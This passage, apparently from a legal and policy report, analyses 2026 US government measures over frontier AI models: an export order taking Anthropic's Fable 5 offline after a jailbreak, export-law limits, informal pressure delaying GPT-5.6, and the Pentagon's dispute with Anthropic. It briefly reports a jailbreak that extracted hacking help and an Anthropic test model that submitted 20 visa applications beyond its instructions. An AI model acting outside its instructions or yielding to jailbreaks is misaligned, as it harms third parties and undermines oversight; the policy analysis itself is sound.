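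Members of Congress sent the Commerce Department a letter with questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to work out which regulation Lutnick had used, so it seems the department still had not shown them its order six days after issuing it.

### Did it reduce risk?

The suspension shows that the US government can take a hosted model offline within hours. Fable 5 went offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, and about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. It helped that Anthropic obeyed the same evening, though it said publicly that the order was a mistake.

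It is much less clear whether the shutdown made anybody safer. Anthropic said on 12 June that it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm, and the officials quoted by Axios and the Washington Post described a danger without citing an attack. If Anthropic's tests on other models are right, an attacker could have used those models throughout June to get the help that Amazon had extracted. But if the officials were right that the technique pointed to a more serious danger, the shutdown may have prevented attacks, though nobody can know how many.

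The new classifier is the only concrete improvement, and Anthropic could have trained it while Fable 5 stayed online. Without the pressure, Anthropic might not have done so, since it still regards what Amazon found as routine defensive work. An order to fix the fault by a set date might have produced the same filter with much less disruption. CAISI may already have the evidence to judge whether the filter justified the 19-day suspension, because it tested the safeguards from both before and after.

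## Do export controls give the United States lawful power over a model's release?

Export controls give the United States only partial lawful power over a model's release. The Commerce Department can probably stop a developer from sending a model's weights abroad and keep foreign employees from handling them. Its power to stop foreigners from using a model over the internet is much more doubtful, and export law gives it no power over Americans who use an American model at home. No court has ruled on any of this, because Commerce lifted the June order before a judge could decide whether it was lawful.

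### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control exports of "items", meaning goods, software or technology. It defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The Act's purposes fit a dangerous AI model quite well, because they include keeping items from people who would use them for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or attacks on critical infrastructure, according to the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019).

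Commerce carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. An exporter looks up its product, checks the destination and the customer, and applies for a licence if the rules require one. A product that isn't on the list can usually leave the country without a licence, unless it is going to an embargoed country or a restricted customer, or is intended for a forbidden use.

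An is-informed letter lets BIS bypass the list. The Act authorises these letters, and the licence requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a regulation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop semiconductor sales to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign person.

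The control applied inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which covers releases of technology or source code to foreign persons. Citizens, permanent residents and some protected groups, such as refugees, are not foreign persons. An engineer from India with a green card could therefore keep working with a controlled model, but a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

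A company would obey an export order first and argue later because of the penalties for disobeying. A person who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to 20 years. The Act also sets a civil fine for each violation of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce has to offer a hearing before it imposes the fine, but the company would have to disobey the order to get that hearing.

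### The two grounds in the June letter

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, the part of the Act on emerging and foundational technologies. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, gives "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example, and isn't limited to particular countries. So far, the section fits the June letter well.

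However, the interim controls are for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, in the United States Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, requires several agencies to work together to identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work, and they must allow public comment. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review took place before the Anthropic order and that none was required.

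On the most natural reading, the agencies first identify a technology, and Commerce then uses interim controls until it has written a full regulation. Commerce could argue that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if it had to finish the identification process first. But Kessler's answer makes more sense if Commerce was relying mainly on its other ground.

That was section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for specific exports of any item within the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries. BIS's May 2024 text covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries on two further lists. BIS does not have to put the item on the control list or consult the public first. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's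 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

The problem is justifying a worldwide restriction when the concern is a short list of countries. Commerce's best argument is diversion. A Chinese officer could open an account through a front company in Singapore, and Anthropic might have no way to tell. The letter of 26 June suggests that Commerce had this risk in mind, because, according to Axios, it described an evaluation of "diversion risks" before it exempted the trusted partners. But the officer could also pose as an American, and the order did not cover Americans. Diversion is an even weaker reason to bar Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company could supervise. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the military-intelligence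 concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Neither ground therefore supports the whole order. Section 4817 has no geographic limit but requires a process that, on Kessler's account, Commerce did not carry out. Section 744.22 requires no such process but applies only to certain countries. Citing both sections doesn't allow Commerce to impose worldwide controls without that process.

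The Act also directs officials to restrict exports only as far as necessary, and it states that American controls are generally less effective when foreign suppliers offer the same thing. Commerce must even have a process for judging whether a comparable foreign item makes a control ineffective. These provisions help Anthropic, which reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, sets out the opposing view that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. That argument is serious and Congress could adopt it, but the 2018 Act gives it less support.

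### Is an answer an export?

Both grounds also apply only if Anthropic exports something. People might describe three different things as giving a foreigner access to a model, but the Act seems to treat them quite differently.

| Act | What the foreign person gets | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the weights to a computer abroad | The whole model | Almost certainly, because the item leaves the country |
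| A foreign employee handles the weights in California | The whole model, or part of it | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A foreign user sends a prompt and receives a reply | An answer | Doubtful, because the weights stay where they are |

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export law applies most clearly to a model's weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he also points out that an order controlling the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the model.

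There is some doubt about whether the deemed export rule covers even employees' access to weights. The regulations exclude object code from the rule. Object code is the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. A developer could argue that weights are closer to object code than to technology, since nobody can read billions of numbers and see how the model works. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that access to weights is still probably a release of technology. That seems right, because someone with the weights and the model's architecture has the entire working model.

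The case against treating a model's answer as an export is strong. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. It reasoned that a provider of rented computing power is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Someone using Fable 5 is in much the same position, because the prompt goes to a computer that holds the weights and only the reply comes back.

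In 2016 BIS also explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Similarly, the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to source code. This comparison applies only to foreign users inside the country, since sending controlled software abroad is an export whether it is source code or object code.

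In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. A bill that never became law is weak evidence of what an older law means, but BIS had pushed for this one, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power.

Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers do this. If the answers together let a rival reproduce much of what the model can do, perhaps the technology has left the country even though no single answer contained it. This is a good argument for restricting an account that sends millions of prompts, but it does little to justify cutting off a Canadian programmer who sends fifty. Commerce could have required a licence only for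 heavy use.

Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answers may sometimes be controlled technology themselves. If a user gets instructions from a model for building something on the control list, those instructions may be information necessary to develop that item, and the user has clearly received them. The list already covers some technology for producing dangerous pathogens and for developing "intrusion software", which attackers use to get into computers. The rule on intrusion software exempts disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, which might cover much of what Amazon's researchers obtained.

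This theory is attractive because it targets the dangerous content. It would justify requiring a licence for certain answers, and a developer could comply by blocking those answers. To ban every answer, Commerce would have to show that the model's filters let through too many dangerous answers, which Anthropic disputes. The June letter did not rely on this theory. It named the two models but identified no listed item that their answers would help anyone to make. Mayer Brown also notes that the regulations use the word "required" where the Act uses "necessary". BIS defines "required" narrowly, which would exclude much general advice.

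A narrower order would have avoided the dispute over what counts as an export. Since December 2022 the Act has let the government control what Americans do in relation to "specific foreign military, security, or intelligence services", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The Act also covers Americans' activities relating to chemical and biological weapons. Commerce could probably use these powers to forbid a developer from serving a Russian intelligence unit, whether or not a model's answer counts as an export, but it couldn't use them to cut off Canada.

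### Published weights and the rule that Commerce withdrew

Export controls are weakest against the public release of a model's weights, which nobody can reverse. The regulations don't cover technology or software that is already "published", which means that anyone can obtain it and pass it on. Commerce therefore generally can't require a license for weights that a developer has already posted publicly. A letter from Commerce before the release might delay it, because the regulations still cover unpublished weights. But the developer would argue that the regulations leave people free to publish, and it would also have a free-speech claim.

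The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this exception might also have helped Anthropic. That is less convincing, because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable 5 but had never given anyone outside the company a copy they could pass on.

Sanctions law protects "informational materials", such as books and films, and the Act generally extends that protection to export controls. Section 4813(b) generally forbids Commerce from using the Act to control anything that sanctions law exempts, and section 4817 repeats the ban for emerging technologies. The essay is therefore also wrong to say that export law has no such limit. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the order, argued that this protection covered the models. It is an open question whether a court would treat a model, or its answers, like a book.

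The control list briefly included model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models trained with less computing than the published models that used the most. BIS did not think any existing model met the test at the time, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The rule applied to weights, so it would not clearly have covered people who only used a model online.

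The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it formally removed the entry on weights in November 2026. Five months earlier, it had used export law to take Fable 5 offline. Commerce can still send a letter about unpublished weights, because section 744.22 applies to any item within the regulations. But a developer can no longer check the control list to find out whether its model needs a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could fix this by using a temporary category on the list to publish the technical features that make a model a concern.

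The November rule mainly concerns chips. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre that the exporter knows will rent more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, among others. BIS says some of this was already illegal under a 2023 rule, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports with some disbelief. WilmerHale doubts that BIS's statutory authority covers the whole rule.

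The rule suggests that BIS no longer considers itself bound by its old advice on cloud services. It may also affect access to models indirectly, since according to Holland & Knight it covers cases where a data centre's customer uses the computing power to provide AI models to a Chinese company. But a chip is plainly an item that somebody exports, so Commerce has an easier case here than it had with Fable 5.

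### What a court could do

An unlawful export order may still be hard to overturn. Section 4821 of the Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company therefore generally can't win by showing that an order was unreasonable, or that Commerce skipped public comment that law would otherwise require. It can still argue that the order violates the Constitution, or that Commerce went outside its powers altogether.

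Courts seldom accept the argument that an agency has exceeded its legal powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company asked to be taken off a list of restricted customers while it challenged its listing. The federal appeals court in Washington refused. It said the company had to show that the government had clearly violated a specific command in the Export Control Reform Act, and probably could not.

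Legion's case would have gone through the same court. Its best argument was perhaps that agencies must identify a technology before Commerce controls it, because that requirement is written into the Act. The argument about answers and exports would have been weaker in court than it is on the merits, since Commerce might only have needed to show that its reading wasn't plainly wrong. The June order could therefore have survived even if it was unlawful on the better reading of the Act.

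Legion filed its suit on 23 June. It said its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 at once and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It planned to ask the court to block the order while the case went on. Arthur Rothrock, its chief executive, worried that the government could later do the same to OpenAI or any other developer, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

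Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and that Legion dropped its claims. Anthropic had the most at stake but never joined the suit. It also needed Commerce's cooperation to get its models back, and any developer in its place would face the same choice. A short order can do a lot of damage and end before an appeal court reviews it.

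Commerce never published anything about the episode in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. By early December, Commerce had announced no new control on a model, but it may have sent other is-informed letters, which are private.

### Americans at home

Export law can't openly stop a developer from releasing a model to Americans. The Act covers exports, re-exports and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. If a developer limits a model to people in the United States whom it has verified as citizens or permanent residents, and keeps the weights away from foreign staff, Commerce has no export to license.

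Americans lost access to Fable 5 under the June order only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in time. Banks routinely check their customers' identities, and AI developers could learn to do the same. They now have a good reason to, because it would let them keep serving American customers under another order. A second order would then achieve much less for the officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn entirely.

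If export controls can't stop a domestic release, that would be a serious gap when a model is dangerous, because an American could use it to attack an American hospital. Officials might send an export letter anyway and rely on the disruption to stop the domestic release, but that would give the developer its best argument in court, which is that Commerce was using an export law to do something Congress had never authorised.

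## How far can a government get by asking?

Export law probably can't stop a developer from releasing a model to Americans, but in June 2026 the Trump administration delayed such a release by asking. OpenAI had planned to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to the public on 26 June. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners first, and everyone else waited about two weeks.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

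OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and that it was starting with trusted partners "at their request". Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" on social media and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The public had the model by 9 July. Perez describes OpenAI as complying under protest.

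Companies seldom admit that officials changed their plans, so Altman's remark is unusually good evidence that asking can work. It is less clear what the delay achieved. The law firm HSF Kramer cites reports that the government wanted time to evaluate "certain security concerns", but does not describe them. The thirteen-day delay was also slightly shorter than the average time needed to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos, so defenders without early access could not have done much with it.

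It is also unclear who chose the partners. HSF Kramer refers to "approved organizations", but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. If officials approved the list, they were restricting access as well as delaying the launch.

### Why a request has force

Companies are more likely to agree to a request when they know what the government could do if they refuse. When OpenAI launched its limited preview, the Commerce Department's order had already kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for two weeks, and OpenAI did not need to be reminded of it.

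A developer can compare the cost of agreeing to a request with the cost of being punished for refusing, multiplied by the chance of punishment. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the developer $50 million and a forced shutdown would cost it $1 billion. Refusing makes financial sense only if the developer thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 5%. A longer delay would cost more, so officials should find it much easier to get a short one.

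The threat can work even if it is unlawful. The developer cares whether officials will act, because winning in court two years later does little to help with this month's launch. Anthropic obeyed the June order despite its doubtful legal grounds.

In October, Emil Michael made the threat explicit. He is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said the executive branch has many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He gave the example of Anthropic, which he said was under export controls within two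 hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. Commerce's letter arrived more than four hours after the government's first reported call, so Michael's figure can be right only if Anthropic's final refusal came more than two hours after that call.

Michael was threatening companies that don't cooperate, which may not be the ones with dangerous models. Commerce's silence since June might mean that the threat was working, or that nobody had refused anything important.

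### What developers have agreed to

CAISI's testing agreements are the oldest part of the voluntary system. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026, according to Perez. In its 2024 announcement, the institute described access to major new models before and after release and joint research on testing them, but mentioned no power to hold a model back. Perez writes that the GPT-5.6 delay was based on these agreements, but they probably explain officials' early access to the model better than OpenAI's willingness to wait.

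Executive Order 14409 added the 30-day early access arrangement in June 2026. Officials are to use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the export controls imposed on Anthropic ten days later a "stark contradiction" of the order's clause against mandatory licensing. The controls didn't strictly contradict the clause, because it covers only its own section of the order and Commerce relied on export law. But a developer who had read the clause on 2 June could reasonably have felt misled.

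The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on such sharing. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since publishing it could help developers train for the test, but a weaker one for keeping the developers' obligations secret.

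### The Accord and the task force

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls work, an outside auditor and oversight by their boards. Trump described this as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He has also called the Accord "morally binding". The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

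By early December the Accord had mostly produced deadlines. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. None of this gives officials a say over whether a particular model is released. A bad audit could still strengthen a later request for a delay, but only if officials see it. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

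Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so it has until about 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

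On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The task force responded with its toughest demand, that AI companies must report and fix such incidents. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The following week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one, so the demand is still a request unless an existing law already requires companies to report.

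The written guidance is gentler. On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing, handling and reporting incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. That document refers to a centre called CAISSI within CAISI's parent agency. This is apparently CAISI under a new name, since Trump has told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The task force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website. If so, this makes sense, because a company has less reason to report an incident if regulators will use the report against it.

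On 4 November Michael promised that the task force would publish the laws that already apply to AI developers within a week or two. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports his warning that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry. Fear of Congress may therefore also help officials get what they ask for.

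### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can go to court to enforce its demands for information. Earlier in 2026 it opened an inquiry that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had taken no formal action against either company by 4 November (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

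The FTC would find it hard to stop a release simply because a model was dangerous. It would have to show that the company had deceived consumers, or was likely to cause them substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by the model's benefits. Proving this could take months or years.

The inquiry can affect a developer's decisions long before then. On the day news of the testimony demand broke, Anthropic warned in a stock market filing that the inquiry might bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Ferguson's two jobs also make the task force's requests harder to refuse, because a company would be refusing the head of the agency investigating it. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department announced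 its own AI task force on 5 November, partly to organise its criminal and civil cases, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto licensing system". He argues that the administration decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them, all without authority from Congress. In his view, the order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every later developer, though he accepts that it may have been legitimate. HSF Kramer, which advises companies, also doubts that the system is voluntary, because a developer that stays out risks sudden export controls.

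The administration argues that no rule requires a developer to take part. Officials can point to the clause in the executive order and to Trump's repeated refusal to regulate. Kupor has also argued against a broad slowdown in AI development, because foreign competitors would carry on.

Conner is right about the incentives, but there is little evidence of a working licensing system. GPT-5.6 is the only model whose developer has publicly said it limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI described the later delays to Astra as its own decisions. Conner also writes that the reported green light for GPT-5.6 formalised government approval, but a phrase in a news story is weak evidence for that.

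The administration seems to have an informal veto over a few companies, which it can use when the request asks little of them and the threat is recent. A licensing law could at least give developers published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. It would also bind developers that refused. The present system offers none of this, and its secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect.

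### When does a request become unlawful?

American officials may try to persuade people not to publish something, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce people into silence. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers followed up. The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, but the Supreme Court held that it was informally censoring books, because distributors reasonably took its notices as threats.

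In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to be lenient with Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show conduct that, in context, a reasonable person would take as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts commonly consider four factors, which the Court treated as useful guides. Applied to GPT-5.6, the factors give a mixed result.

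| Factor | Suggests coercion | Suggests persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Altman called the request "bad news" | He and OpenAI both described it as a request |
| The official's power over the company | Commerce had just taken a rival's models offline | The executive order gives no power to block a release |
| Whether the company felt threatened | It gave up a launch it had planned | It did not publicly say that it felt threatened |
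| Any mention of consequences | Michael named export controls in October | He spoke three months after the release |

On this evidence, OpenAI would probably have had a weak case in June, though the private conversations could change that. A developer that received a similar request after October would have a stronger case, because by then Michael, who is responsible for the government's relationship with the developers, had publicly named a punishment for not cooperating.

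Both cases protect speech, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. If it doesn't, a developer would have to argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers. That would be difficult too, because courts generally review only agency decisions that are final and have legal consequences, and a request formally has none.

Customers face another obstacle to suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued over the Biden administration's pressure on platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court dismissed their claims without deciding whether the pressure was coercive. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts, and the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had caused the removals they complained about or was likely to cause more. A customer who went without GPT-5.6 could use Altman's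 statement to show that the government was the cause, but would have trouble showing that the government was about to do the same again. In Astra's case, the customer would have trouble proving the government's role as well.

### Why companies seldom sue

A lawsuit would almost certainly have lasted longer than OpenAI's 13-day delay. The NRA sued Vullo in 2018 and won at the Supreme Court six years later, but in 2025 an appeals court held that she was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer would also have to prove what officials said on the phone, and it would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

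The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that companies consider negotiating first, as Anthropic did in June. Anthropic has sued the Pentagon, but over a formal designation that threatened its government business. A company is more likely to go to court when the harm is lasting and there is a document that a judge can strike down.

### Who can say no?

Asking works best when the developer has a lot to lose in the United States and is asked to wait only a few days. It may fail when officials want a delay of months, particularly if the developer expects a rival to release something similar in the meantime. If the developer refuses and releases the model, officials have to find a legal power to act or let the refusal stand. Letting it stand would weaken their next request to other developers.

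A developer with no federal business has no government contracts to lose. The FTC and the Justice Department still have jurisdiction over it, so officials would keep some influence, but probably not enough to settle the matter in a week. A small company may also be outside the arrangements through which officials would normally ask. Even the largest companies have not all joined the same arrangements. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not one of the six companies in the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but are not among the five developers that Perez lists as having testing agreements.

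American requests have the least influence on foreign developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, are Chinese companies that answer to the Chinese government, and neither has signed the Accord. US officials could threaten their American business or ask the Chinese government to intervene, but neither step would help once the weights are public.

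## How much leverage does the government have as a customer?

A government can set terms for the AI it buys and take its business elsewhere if a developer refuses them. This gives officials limited leverage over frontier developers, because most of the developers' revenue comes from other customers. The Trump administration tested its leverage in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models, so the dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer as a customer, but not whether such pressure can make a model safer.

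### The tools

The mildest tool is a contract condition, such as a security standard or a right to test the product. It binds only a company that signs. If the company breaks it, the agency can claim damages or end the contract. An agency can also decline to buy, and federal contracts normally let the government terminate for its own convenience, even when the supplier has done nothing wrong.

Keeping a company out of future contracts is harder. An agency normally has to suspend or debar it under procedures that let the company answer the charges. Two statutes also let the government designate a company a supply-chain risk, which is faster. The designation is a finding that buying from the company would endanger government systems, and it can also stop contractors from using the company's products in their government work.

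| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | Executive agencies generally |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate the technology, add unwanted functions or extract data |
| What must come first | Consultation, a written finding that milder measures are unavailable, and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the company, and a showing that milder measures are unavailable |
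| Whom it binds | Suppliers of technology for the Pentagon's national security systems | Prime contractors and subcontractors on the agency's contracts |

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the difference between "adversary" and "any person" later decided the litigation, and contractors have to remove a company's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. A company has 60 days to challenge a section 4713 exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

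### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written rules, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had it.

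In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. The argument was therefore largely about who decides how the military can use Claude. Anthropic thought that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump,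 argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. A buyer and a seller who disagree like this usually stop doing business, and Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth instead told Anthropic on 24 February that if it did not accept the term by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

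A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The Pentagon completed the paperwork on 3 March, using both statutes. It based the designation on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, called the company an unacceptable national security threat. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

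### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one under each statute. In California, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had objected openly. She also held that Hegseth had not explained why milder measures wouldn't work, and that the required risk assessment had come from Michael when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

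The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on section 4713. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute does not require malice and that Hegseth reasonably feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that section 4713 required the same malicious intent as section 3252. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped the notice it owed Anthropic, but called this harmless.

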